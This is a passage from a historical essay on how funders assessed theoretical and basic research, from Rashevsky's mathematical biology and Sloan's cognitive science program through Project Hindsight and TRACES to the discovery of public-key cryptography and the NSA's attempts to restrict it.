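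In McCulloch and Pitts's model, a neuron either fires or does not at each time step. Suppose a neuron needs two excitatory signals to fire. If two other neurons each have one connection to it, it fires only when both of them fired at the previous step, so it computes "and." If each has two connections to it, either neuron alone can make it fire, which gives "or." An inhibitory connection gives "not." McCulloch and Pitts showed that networks of such neurons correspond to statements in the logic that Shannon had applied to telephone relays.

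John von Neumann drew on the paper in his later work on computers and automata, and it became a starting point for artificial intelligence. The University at Buffalo's *7±2 Key Dates in Cognitive Science*, which summarizes a history by Margaret Boden, lists the paper first.

The Rockefeller Foundation's part in McCulloch and Pitts's paper was indirect. It had supported Householder, whose model Pitts started from, and had helped to keep Rashevsky's group going, though it hadn't wanted to pay for the group's journal. Rashevsky's own models treated nerve activity as continuous and used differential equations, and he later conceded that logic was the better tool. But he provided a seminar, the journal and a place for Pitts, who, according to a close friend, never called any other department home. McCulloch said that he and Pitts could publish the paper thanks to Rashevsky's defense of mathematical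 ideas in biology. McCulloch and Pitts might have met anyway, since both were in Chicago, but it is hard to think of another biological journal that would have printed the result in 1943.

The group's *Bulletin* still exists under a slightly different name, and admirers founded the Society for Mathematical Biology in Rashevsky's memory. By 2004, Abraham had counted more than 30 centers for mathematical biology in four countries. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two founders of artificial intelligence, named Rashevsky as an influence. But in a 1951 review, Simon had doubted that any one of the models in Rashevsky's book on social behavior would survive in recognizable form. Mathematical biologists today often distance themselves from Rashevsky's work.

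### Sloan's fellowships

The Sloan Foundation has long given many small grants to individual researchers. Around 1989, when the mathematician Ralph Gomory became its president, it had more than $550 million in assets and gave away about $20 million a year, nearly 90% of it for science fellowships and programs, according to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*. The best known were about 100 research fellowships for young scientists. Sloan chooses the fellows on nomination and record and asks for no project results, so a theorist who has no results for several years can hold a fellowship as easily as an experimenter. The foundation has named fellows for 2026, according to the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's *Press Releases*.

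A Sloan committee judges people, as Bell Labs' annual review did, but the Bell Labs managers knew the people they ranked and saw them every year, while a Sloan committee mostly sees an early reputation. Even if many fellows later do well, that would not show that the committee can predict achievement. The fellows might have done well anyway, the money might have helped, or the title might have impressed the people who hired them. Separating these explanations would require following the nominees who narrowly missed. The European count of approved and rejected young biologists comes closest, but it does not remove the effect of the award. It found many wrong decisions, and fellowship committees probably do not do much better with theorists, whose early papers are harder to assess.

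### Sloan and the science of the mind

Fellowships support scattered individuals, so when Sloan wanted to help build a field it set up a special program. The psychologist George Miller gives a participant's account in *The cognitive revolution* (Miller, 2003). He had tried to apply Shannon's information theory to the mind and, after some early success, found that it explained little about how people think. He dated the conception of cognitive science to September 11, 1956, the second day of a symposium on information theory at MIT. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon presented a computer program that did logic, Noam Chomsky presented his theory of grammar, and Miller talked about the limits of short-term memory. He left feeling that these were all parts of one larger subject.

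Sloan became interested only in 1976, twenty years later. It had just finished a successful program in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. They chose the name "cognitive science". In 1977 Miller heard that a staff member, after conversations at MIT, was considering recommending artificial intelligence instead. Miller argued, "shamelessly" by his own account, that the money would then be spent on computers, and that artificial intelligence was only one part of a movement that included psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy. It helped that people were accusing the foundation of having become part of MIT's endowment. Sloan accepted the argument from Miller, whose own discipline stood to gain.

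The foundation then asked a committee to describe the state of the field and recommend what to do. The committee met once, in Kansas City. Its members soon found that each knew one discipline and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours they became unwilling to judge one another's subjects. Each instead wrote a summary of his own field, and three editors, including Miller, "patched together" a report, *Cognitive Science in 1978*.

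The report's one diagram placed the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with lines joining 11 of the 15 possible pairs. The editors drew a line wherever they thought a well-defined area of joint research already existed, such as computational linguistics between computer science and linguistics. The lines were evidence that neighboring disciplines could work together, but much weaker evidence that all six could become one science, and the committee's own meeting suggested that they could not. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) write that the founders had in mind a cohesive subject matter, complementary methods and integrated theories.

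A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it. Sloan gave several universities grants on condition that they use them to promote communication between disciplines. A program officer can check that condition without understanding the science, by finding out whether the linguists and the computer scientists have started a joint seminar. Seminars and symposia of this kind flourished for several years. Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school used one of the smaller grants to start what became cognitive neuroscience.

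Miller regretted that Sloan did not follow up the program. Cognitive science lasted, but it is hard to credit the foundation for that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Science* reports that more than sixty universities in North America and Europe have set up cognitive science programs. But it dates the field's society and journal to the mid-1970s, before Sloan's grants, so researchers were already organizing the field. By the early 1990s the National Science Foundation had its own cognitive science initiative, and Stillings (1993), in *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science*, reports on a workshop the NSF held on teaching the subject.

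The unified theory did not arrive. Miller came to prefer the plural, "cognitive sciences," and noted that some veterans doubted whether the program had succeeded. A harsher critic, writing in Times Higher Education's *Lost in a mind field* (2001), recalled the foundation money and high hopes of the 1970s and thought the field had since often lapsed into dry, repetitive scholasticism. Lakatos had made a similar criticism of Carnap's work on confirmation.

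Sloan later returned to theory by funding centers for theoretical neuroscience. Its *1999 Annual Report* lists neuroscience among the fields of research the foundation supported directly. The *2004 Annual Report* has a heading for theoretical neurobiology, which the *2005 Annual Report* no longer has.

### Five years in

By 1939 Weaver knew nearly everything about Rashevsky's theory that he would ever know. Several careful readers had told him that it lacked contact with biology, reviewers had said so in print, and Rashevsky had needed his own journal. Linderstrøm-Lang is a good example of the reliable doubters described in the Danish study of reviewers. Weaver could not have learned about Pitts from any of this, because Pitts had not yet joined the group. He did notice the best sign available, which was that Householder, a capable mathematician, had joined the group and was learning biology.

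Five years after the 1978 report, Sloan's officers could see that people from different departments were talking to each other, which was what they had paid for, but not whether the talk was leading to a theory of the mind. Their conditions did not require anyone to show that it was.

Physiologists ignored Rashevsky's models, probably because he had little contact with experimenters. Hill used similar mathematics but tested it, and physiologists paid attention to his work. Cognitive science included experimental psychologists from the beginning, so nobody in the field could work for long without having to consider data.

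It explains much less about why one program has the better reputation. Sloan joined a movement with twenty years of results behind it, while Rockefeller took a far greater risk by starting with one unemployed physicist. People also judge the two by different standards. If university programs, a society and a journal count as success, both fields have succeeded, but neither has produced the general theory that its founders hoped for.

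The 1943 paper also weakens the case for making contact with experiments a condition of funding. McCulloch had spent years in the laboratory mapping connections in monkeys' brains. Yet he and Pitts called their networks fictitious, cited only mathematicians and logicians, and knew that real neurons don't behave so neatly. The idea proved most useful in computing, where engineers could build parts that are either on or off. A physiologist asked to review the paper in 1943 could fairly have repeated most of the objections to Rashevsky.

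## The first studies of whether basic research pays, 1963 to 1976

Warren Weaver could judge Rashevsky's program by writing to people who had read the papers, but the US Defense Department was funding far too much research for any official to follow that way. Before 1940 the military had spent so little on research that managing it was no problem. Between 1945 and 1963 it spent about $10 billion on science and technology, and by then people had begun to ask what the money had bought.

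Project Hindsight, which ran from 1963 to 1967, was an attempt to answer challenges to the Pentagon's research spending with data. One challenge, according to the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), was that NASA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) already supported enough research to meet most military needs, so the Pentagon could cut its own. Harold Brown, who directed the Pentagon's research and engineering, ordered the full study in July 1965, after some pilot work. He wanted to know how much research had improved new weapons relative to its cost, and what kind of management had made it useful.

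### How Hindsight counted

The study covered 20 military systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a radar and a navigation satellite. A team of scientists and engineers compared each one with the older equipment that did the same job and listed what was new. For each new feature, they asked the engineer who had used the idea who it came from, then asked that person the same question, and so on until they reached whoever had thought of it. They had about three months for each system.

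The teams counted "events," each a new idea and the work that tested it. The howitzer needed only five to seven events to improve on its predecessor, while the Minuteman II missile needed about 50 to improve on the Minuteman I. The teams found 710 events in all, perhaps a third to a half of what a longer search would have found.

An event counted as science if it was theory or experiment about natural phenomena, and as technology if it produced something like a new material, device or technique. Of the events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. The office also distinguished two kinds of basic research. Directed research starts with somebody's problem and ends with a report to that person, while undirected research starts with an observation and ends with a report to other scientists. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, published a summary in *Science* in 1967.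 It classed 0.3% of the events, or about two out of 710, as undirected science.

Theory-first programs mostly resemble undirected research, so this looked very bad for them. But some of Hindsight's other findings were more favorable to theory. Four groups of scientific events, including information and filter theory, mattered to many systems. Most of the research in these groups had nothing to do with any particular weapon, but the people who guided it knew design engineers' problems in detail, an arrangement close to the one at Bell Labs.

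The teams also found that people outside the circle of recognized experts had made important scientific contributions. In the cases they examined, colleagues had known about the work and disagreed sharply about its merit, and each time the researcher left the group and found money elsewhere. The office concluded that every field needs several funders. These cases give only a weak reason to distrust the consensus of close colleagues, because the sample could not include researchers who broke away and achieved nothing.

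### The objection about time

The Pentagon circulated an early version in 1966, and the NSF, which exists largely to fund basic research, was among the agencies that objected. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) reports that the draft called the contribution of recent undirected science "very small," but the published version said instead that research had contributed most when it was "oriented," meaning aimed at a need. Physics Today's *University Physics Budgets Will Be Tightest This Fall*, from April 1967, reports that several scientists attacked the study as misleading and myopic.

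The critics had a point that Hindsight did not look back far enough. The teams generally traced technology to about 1945 and accepted some science from as early as 1935. They treated everything older as common knowledge and did not count it. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering itself pointed out that engineers had used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations in these weapons far more often than any recent discovery. It conceded that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from Hindsight about the long-term value of undirected research.

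Hindsight found that for directed basic research, the median time from an event to its use in a weapon's design was nine years. For undirected research it could be 20 years or more, and the study went back only about that far. The office thought undirected research had helped mainly by training the scientists and engineers who did the later work and by producing instruments they used.

### TRACES

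The NSF commissioned its own study, TRACES (1968), from the Illinois Institute of Technology. The researchers chose five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in computer memory) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique in chemistry). They traced the research behind them as far back as the 1850s. The research behind ferrites, for example, began with crystal chemistry in 1895, continued in telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism, often with gaps of many years, and ended with the computers of the early 1950s.

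About 70% of the events turned out to be "non-mission" research, which the researchers defined as a search for knowledge without special regard for its application. The abstract of the National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* presents such research as the origin of the innovation in all the cases. It peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation appeared. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine gives the share of each kind of research that was complete at three dates:

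| Years before the innovation | Non-mission research complete | Mission-oriented research complete |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

So 40% of the non-mission work was done between 30 and 20 years before anyone had a product. This was one of the first measurements of how long a funder of basic research should expect to wait, and it roughly agrees with Hindsight's figure for undirected work. The two studies differed much more on how much such research mattered than on how long it took to be useful.

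The figure covers only research that succeeded, so funders cannot use it to decide how long to wait before concluding that a program has failed. It probably also understates the average delay, because it comes from tracing innovations back to earlier research. Suppose that half of all successful theories take 10 years to find a use and half take 30, and that the amount of research doubles every 20 years. Someone who traces this year's innovations back will find two fast theories for every slow one, because scientists did twice as much research 10 years ago as 30 years ago. The average delay for those theories is about 17 years, while the average for all successful theories is 20.

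### Comroe and Dripps

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study in *Science* of the ten most important advances in treating the heart and lungs over the previous 30 years. According to Speaking of Research's *In defense of “The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science”* (2010), they and their consultants examined 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential to the advances. They then classified a smaller set of key articles and found that 62% reported basic research and about 41% had no clinical aim.

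Funders of medical research cited the 62% figure for decades. *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (Times Higher Education, 2003) reports that Jonathan Grant of the research institute Rand and his colleagues went back to the study and found its method ambiguous. The figure depends on someone deciding which articles are essential and which are basic, and another reader could decide differently.

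### Why the answers differ

The gap between Hindsight and TRACES can't be explained entirely by how far back each one looked, though that is the usual explanation. Of every 100 TRACES events, about 70 were non-mission, and 30% of those, or 21, happened in the last 20 years before the innovation. At least 62% of the other 30 events, or 19, did too. If TRACES had looked back only 20 years, non-mission research would still have made up between 41% and 53% of its events, compared with 0.3% for undirected science in Hindsight.

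Much of the remaining gap probably comes from what each study set out to explain. Hindsight measured the difference between a weapon and its predecessor, so it left out any science that both depended on. The TRACES researchers chose innovations that were new in kind, so they excluded no science in this way. They also stopped counting events when the innovation appeared, whereas the Hindsight teams kept counting while engineers developed the weapon. For Minuteman II, about 60% of the events came after development had begun, and few of those were likely to be science.

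The categories also differed. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, each TRACES team classified its events independently, using less complete rules than Hindsight's, and may have counted too many of them as non-mission research. Shannon's theory of communication could have counted as non-mission research, because he pursued it for its own sake, or as directed research, because it extended Hartley's work for the telephone company.

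Hindsight also counted every event equally, which makes rare, fundamental advances look unimportant. The invention of the transistor counted as one event, the same as a better way to weld aluminum. The office defended this by saying that a transistor is no use in a missile's computer if the other parts are too big and leaky to go with it. That is true, but engineers who lack one kind of capacitor can often use another, while before the transistor they had only vacuum tubes.

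Hindsight seems to have been done carefully. Two of its teams studied the same torpedo separately. One listed almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other's. Their results by cost, source of money and type of laboratory were essentially the same. The method gave consistent answers to the question the Pentagon had chosen. It may not be a coincidence that the Pentagon's study favored research with a military purpose and the NSF's study favored the kind of research the NSF pays for.

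An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine defends Hindsight's 20-year limit. If the limit had cut off a lot of important work, the teams should have found many events close to it, but the number fell steeply as they went further back. This argument is fair but not decisive, because the teams found events by asking people where they had got their ideas. That method could miss old ideas, which reach engineers through textbooks when nobody is left to interview.

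### Only successes

All three studies have survivorship bias because they began with something that worked and traced its origins. They can estimate what share of successes depended on basic research, but not how often basic research leads to a success. A trace could find the same 70 useful pieces of non-mission research whether scientists had carried out 700 such projects, of which one in ten proved useful, or 70,000, of which one in a thousand did.

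The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering admitted that it had studied only successes and had no control group. It explained that failure is hard to define in research. The Navaho missile, for instance, never entered service, but the project produced a great deal of technology that other projects used. The office still argued that management styles that had produced fewer useful results must have failed at least slightly more often. That doesn't follow, because if nine in ten laboratories are run the same way, they will produce about nine in ten of the useful results even if the style makes no difference.

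Hindsight made one comparison that took failures into account, because it used total spending. The Pentagon spent about $10 billion on research in the period, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. The Pentagon had directly funded 85% of the events, which works out to roughly 60 useful events per billion dollars of its money and 18 per billion from everyone else. Military money predictably produced more military technology, but the same calculation for undirected research would have been very informative. It required only an estimate of what the Pentagon had spent on such research since 1945.

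### The Mansfield Amendment

Congress restricted military research spending without such an estimate. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121*, known as the Mansfield Amendment after Senator Mike Mansfield, became law on November 19, 1969. It barred the Pentagon from spending that year's research money on any project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." In April 1970, Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, to check that the Pentagon was complying, which led to the GAO report *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*.

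Hindsight probably had little to do with the amendment. Physics Today wrote in 1967 that Congress had hardly noticed the study, and the Pentagon restricted the final report, dated October 1969, until September 1970. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, published in Science for the People, a magazine of activist scientists, connects the amendment with campus protests against military research during the Vietnam War. On that account, the amendment was meant to limit the military's influence on science, not to get better value from research.

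Still, the amendment required every project to start with an identifiable military need, which Hindsight had found in retrospect in many successful projects. Hindsight's data suggest that this was too strict even for a funder who cared only about weapons. About 39% of the useful events were not directed at the requirements of a specific system. Some of those would have passed the test, since a military function is broader than a weapon. But it might have been hard to show a "direct and apparent" connection for much of the work on information theory and transistors when it began.

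In February 1970 Physics Today expected the amendment to reduce funding by less than the 13–15% cut that basic and applied research was already taking that year, with fundamental physics perhaps bearing most of it. Some university researchers worried that if they called their work militarily relevant to keep a grant, they would have to defend it to militant students. Many others welcomed the prospect of less military influence.

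Mathematics was vulnerable to the amendment for the same reason as fundamental physics, because few theorems have an apparent military function when someone proves them. Computing was in a better position. Hindsight's 20 systems included a computer for aiming artillery, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (later DARPA) kept building the Arpanet, which had carried its first message three weeks before the amendment became law. Computer scientists have often blamed the amendment for the agency's turn toward applied projects in the 1970s, and it may well have contributed. But military research budgets had been shrinking since the mid-1960s, and the agency's later rules for selecting projects had other causes too. Nobody has cleanly separated the effect of the law from that of smaller budgets.

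In October 1970 the U.S. Congress loosened the strict wording for research that military contractors chose for themselves and charged to the government. That research now needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. A mathematician could meet a test like that by describing a plausible use, even if no one expected it to happen.

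## Public-key cryptography and its funders, 1970 to 1985

Cryptography had an obvious military function, so it could have passed Senator Mansfield's test more easily than most branches of mathematics. For the same reason, governments did most of it in secret, and hardly any university researchers worked on it in the early 1970s. Public-key cryptography now protects online payments. Employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, discovered it first and told only their allies. Researchers at American universities rediscovered it a few years later, with very little money and against the advice of most of the experts they asked.

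### GCHQ, 1970 to 1974

Older ciphers work only if the sender and the receiver already share a secret key, so somebody has to deliver the keys in advance by a safe route. James Ellis, a GCHQ cryptographer, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that by the 1960s the armed forces needed so many keys that managing them was difficult. Like everyone else, he thought that sharing keys in advance was unavoidable, because a receiver who knew nothing that an eavesdropper didn't seemed unable to read a message that the eavesdropper couldn't.

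Ellis changed his mind after reading a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear the noise as well as the speech and couldn't separate them. The scheme wasn't practical, but it needed no shared key, because the receiver took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis asked himself whether ordinary encrypted messages could work the same way, and within minutes he had a proof that they could.

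Ellis's proof, written up in January 1970, treats encryption as a series of lookups in three enormous tables that anyone may own. The receiver picks a random number, looks it up in the first table and sends the sender the result. The sender uses that result and the message to find an entry in the second table, and sends it back. The third table turns this entry and the receiver's original number into the message. If the tables are big and random enough, nobody else can work backwards to the receiver's number and read the message. Ellis had shown only that this kind of encryption was logically possible. No one could ever build such tables, and Schneier calls the scheme thoroughly impractical in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

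James Ellis considered his number theory too weak to find a usable method of public-key encryption, so he left the search to others. For more than three years they found only flawed ideas. Some of them thought the idea was "crazy" and that there had to be a reason it couldn't work, according to Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*. Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973 after giving up a doctorate in number theory. Within about six weeks his mentor described the problem to him, and he solved it at home that evening. He thinks it helped that he hadn't realised how many people had already tried.

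His method relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy and recovering them from the product is hard. Take 5 and 7, though real primes have a hundred digits or more. The receiver keeps them secret and announces their product, 35. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power, divides by 35 and sends the remainder, which is 18. The receiver multiplies 5 − 1 by 7 − 1 to get 24, and looks for a number that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 35 and divided by 24. That number is 11. Raising 18 to the 11th power and dividing by 35 leaves 2, the original message. An eavesdropper who can't split 35 into its primes can't find the 11. (Cocks did the decoding in two smaller steps, which is faster.)

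*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) also estimates the work involved. For a 100-digit product, its formulas give at most tens of millions of steps for the users and more than 10²⁵ for an eavesdropper. Mathematicians have since found faster ways to factor, so modern keys are longer, but the gap between the users' work and the eavesdropper's is still huge. A couple of months after Cocks's note, Malcolm Williamson, his colleague and childhood friend, brought Ellis a different method, and later a simpler one for agreeing on a key.

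### What the managers decided

Ellis wrote his history as a personal account, in which he declined to evaluate the work and did not record what his managers thought of it. Cocks, however, told Chalkdust that GCHQ was impressed, shared the idea with allied agencies and thought very seriously about using it, but concluded that it was too expensive. It would have needed special hardware and would still have been slow, and the aim had been to save money on delivering keys. Cocks believes this conclusion was correct at the time.

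GCHQ's managers probably judged the mathematics and the engineering correctly but still missed most of the method's value. They compared it with the cost of delivering keys to government users. Almost nobody else used cryptography then, and Cocks admits he did not foresee the internet either. Bankers or computer companies might have seen other uses, but secrecy kept them from hearing about the method. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* reports that one purpose of the secrecy was to hide how closely GCHQ was working with its American counterpart, the National Security Agency (NSA). GCHQ did not disclose the discovery until 1997, and The Register's *GCHQ* (2016) reports that the agency released two of Ellis's original papers in March 2016.

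GCHQ paid for theory in a similar way to Bell Labs. It employed people who could do mathematics, gave them practical problems and did not ask for a proposal first. The two main steps took Ellis a few minutes and Cocks one evening. GCHQ contributed mainly by having a number theorist on the staff and a colleague who told him about the problem.

### Merkle's puzzles

In the autumn of 1974, Ralph Merkle was an undergraduate at Berkeley with no background in cryptography. He wondered how two people could communicate privately if an enemy already knew everything they knew and could hear everything they sent. He first tried to prove that it was impossible, and when he couldn't, he looked for a way to do it.

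Merkle's computer security course required two project proposals. In *Project Proposal*, Merkle (1974) suggested that the two sides of a communication guess at keywords, scramble the guesses in a way that nobody can reverse, and compare the scrambled versions until two match. He assured the reader that he was not joking. If each side makes 10,000 guesses from 100 million possible keywords, a match is fairly likely. At 1,000 guesses a second, making those guesses takes ten seconds, while an enemy with the same equipment needs about a day to try every keyword.

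Merkle soon replaced guessing with puzzles, which need less memory. Suppose Alice makes a million puzzles, each containing a random serial number and a secret key, and locks each one with a weak cipher that has only a million possible settings. She sends them all to Bob, who picks one, tries settings until it opens, and tells Alice its serial number. Alice looks up the matching secret key, which they now share. Making the puzzles takes Alice about a million steps, and opening one takes Bob at most a million.

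The eavesdropper has every puzzle and the serial number, but doesn't know which puzzle contains that number. On average she has to open about half a million of them, at about half a million steps each, or 250 billion steps in all. At Merkle's 1,000 steps a second, Bob needs 17 minutes at most and the eavesdropper needs about eight years.

Merkle recalled in an interview printed in *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (2002) that his instructor, Lance Hoffman, didn't understand the idea and told him to do his other project, on data compression. Merkle rewrote the proposal more simply, got the same answer and dropped the course. He has published the rewritten version with Hoffman's comments, but the fuller account of the exchange is his own. The original proposal is hard to follow in places, and Martin Hellman, who later supervised Merkle at Stanford, guessed that Hoffman had about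 100 students.

### The referee and the editor

Most of the other Berkeley faculty Merkle asked told him they couldn't supervise a thesis on the subject, according to his *The development of Public Key Cryptography*. Bob Fabry, who taught operating systems, read a draft and told him to publish it and "win fame and fortune." In August 1975 Merkle sent it to *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing journal.

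The journal's referee, whom the editor described as an experienced cryptography expert, wrote that the paper was "not in the main stream of present cryptography thinking." He added that experience showed it was extremely dangerous to send key information in the clear. Merkle says in *Public-Key Cryptography* that the referee had failed to understand the proposal. That seems right, because the paper explained how to do this safely, and the referee called it unsafe but identified no flaw in the method.

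The editor, Susan Graham, wrote a better letter (Graham 1975). She was bothered that the paper cited no literature, and asked whether anyone had considered the approach and rejected it. Merkle later pointed out that there was no literature to cite. But Graham also asked why squaring the work would deter an eavesdropper who could put many code-breakers to work at once. This was a real weakness, because an eavesdropper with a million machines, one for each puzzle, would finish about as quickly as Bob. Like Ellis, Merkle had shown that public-key cryptography was possible, and his method was much closer to practical, but it wasn't good enough to protect anything from a government. He wrote to Hellman in February 1976 that the solution was only partial.

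The paper went through several more rounds of review. One draft grew from five pages to 43 as Merkle tried to make it clearer. A later referee called the paper unclear, and the last one called the idea simple and wanted the paper much shorter. The paper appeared in April 1978. Merkle believes the referees understood the idea only after somebody else had made it familiar.

Like Turing and Doob, the referee was well qualified but wrongly doubted a theory that succeeded. Graham's doubt was more useful than the referee's because it was about a particular number, which anyone could check.

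### Hellman's spare money

Hellman was an information theorist who became interested in cryptography partly through a wartime paper by Shannon. In *Work on Cryptography*, he recalls that his research funding was for more usual areas of information theory, so he worked on cryptography in what little spare time he had. He did not yet feel ready to propose a project on it. Almost all his colleagues told him he was foolish to work on it. They argued that the NSA had an enormous budget and decades of experience, so he was unlikely to find anything new, and that if he did, the government would classify it.

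Both warnings were sensible, since GCHQ had already discovered what Hellman was about to find, and American officials did try to restrict his field. But his colleagues wrongly assumed that a discovery is worthless to the public if a secret agency already has it.

In 1974 Whitfield Diffie, who had been travelling around the country asking people about cryptography, visited IBM. A mathematician there couldn't tell him much but suggested he look up Hellman. Diffie and Hellman planned to meet for half an hour but talked until about 11 at night. To keep Diffie at Stanford, Hellman "found a small amount of money in a research grant," he recalled in Communications of the ACM's *Q&A*. After Merkle got in touch, Hellman brought him to Stanford too, first for a summer and then for a doctorate.

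An agency that paid for information theory had given a professor enough discretion to support two unusual people, and he did so. No funder decided to pay for public-key cryptography itself at this stage. The nearest thing to an outside endorsement came from James Massey, who edited the *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory*. Hellman told Plutte (2011), in *Martin Hellman*, that Massey liked the direction of his work and invited him to write a paper before he and Diffie had thought of public keys. The paper became "New Directions in Cryptography," published in November 1976. The invitation gave them an easier way into print than Merkle had. But according to Merkle, a shorter paper they had circulated earlier that year had excited nobody.

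"New Directions" explained that a key could have a public part for locking messages and a private part for opening them. If the private part can also sign documents, anyone with the public part can check a signature but can't forge one. Diffie and Hellman didn't yet have a complete system like this, but they had a way for two people to agree on a secret key. Suppose everybody knows the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder when 2³ is divided by 11, which is 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and sends the remainder for 2⁴, which is 5. Alice then calculates 5³, Bob calculates 8⁴, and both get a remainder of 4 when they divide by 11. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to compute the shared number from the transmitted ones on an ordinary computer.

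### RSA and the vague proposal

Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised the missing system in April 1977. RSA, named after them, is essentially Cocks's method, except that users can choose the first exponent. Its inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

| | GCHQ, in secret | In the open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974 |
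| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 |
| Simple key agreement | Williamson, written up August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 |

Several researchers independently discovered public-key cryptography within seven years, so a refusal by any one funder probably would not have delayed the idea for long. Shannon's theory is a different kind of case, because nobody has found another person who developed it so soon after he did.

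The NSF paid for Rivest's work on RSA. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that the NSA had reviewed the grant application and approved it. According to an internal NSA history, the wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat." A passage quoted in *Some bits from the 1981 NSA COMSEC Guide* says the agency returned the application to the NSF without comment.

A precisely stated problem is usually a good sign, but in this case a precise proposal might have lost Rivest the grant. He may well have been vague because he didn't yet know what he would find. The most knowledgeable reviewers in the country could not have predicted RSA from his application, so a less knowledgeable funder could hardly have done better.

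### The NSF and the NSA

In 1975 an NSF grantee asked whether the NSA alone had the legal right to fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no basis for that, according to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982). In May 1977 two NSA representatives visited the NSF, and a program officer agreed to send them cryptography proposals for review, on the condition that any negative recommendation come with reasons. The NSF kept the right to fund proposals the NSA opposed.

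That July an NSA employee wrote from his home address to the engineers' institute that published Hellman's papers, warning that its authors might be breaking the law on arms exports. A Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own. Stanford's lawyer advised Hellman to present two papers himself at an October symposium, because a long court case would damage his students' careers more than his. Hellman read the papers out while the students, Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, stood beside him.

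A more direct conflict over money came in 1980. In July and August, Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had concluded that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and it suggested that both men contact the agency about funding instead. Adleman feared that the government would classify his work. Landau notes in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the dispute reached the front page of the *New York Times* on August 27.

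The NSF approved Adleman's grant on December 9, 1980. Its terms required him to show the NSF any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing them. MIT objected that the requirement conflicted with MIT policy and was unnecessary, since the university already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts. After the two sides agreed on new wording, Rivest received his grant on September 25, 1981. The NSA also set up its own program of unclassified grants and made the first award in fiscal year 1982.

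The NSA, the best-informed judge of this research, wanted to restrict it because it expected the results to matter. A civilian funder might have learned more from that opposition than from any referee's report. According to the NSA's internal history, the agency regarded the Diffie-Hellman technique as classified. GCHQ had shared its discovery with allied agencies years before, so the NSA's confidence probably came at least partly from already knowing the result. By 1980 the NSA also knew that Adleman and Rivest had invented RSA. Its reviewers noticed nothing when they had only a vague proposal to go on.

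Researchers later sent papers to the NSA under a voluntary scheme. By 1982 it had received about 46 and raised concerns about two. Objections this rare could be a strong signal, but nobody has published a comparison of what became of those two papers and the others.

Both sides expected the results to matter sooner than they did. Hellman and Diffie thought commercial encryption would be a big business within five or at most ten years, and it took about twice as long. Inman said much later that foreign users had taken up the new methods more slowly than he had feared. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. A funder who believed either side and checked after ten years would have been disappointed.

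### Zero-knowledge proofs

The next important idea in the field posed a different problem because it took years to define. It grew out of a proposal by Shamir, Rivest and Adleman for playing poker over the telephone by encrypting the cards. Richard Lipton noticed that the encryption preserved an arithmetical property, so a player could sometimes tell high cards from low ones. Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, asked what it would mean to hide everything about a card. They decided that an encryption is safe if an opponent who sees one of two messages in encrypted form can do only negligibly better than chance at telling which one it is. Cryptographers have since used definitions in this style for much more ambitious schemes, including fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it.

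At the end of a game, the players also want to prove that they played fairly without revealing the secret numbers behind their encryption. Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff called such a proof zero-knowledge. Goldwasser's *Zero knowledge probabilistic proof systems* gives a simple example. A prover claims that a public number *y* is the remainder when the square of some secret number *x* is divided by another public number, *N*. She picks a random number *r* and sends the remainder of *r*². The verifier tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for *r* or *r* times *x*. He squares the answer and checks that it is consistent with *y* and the number she sent.

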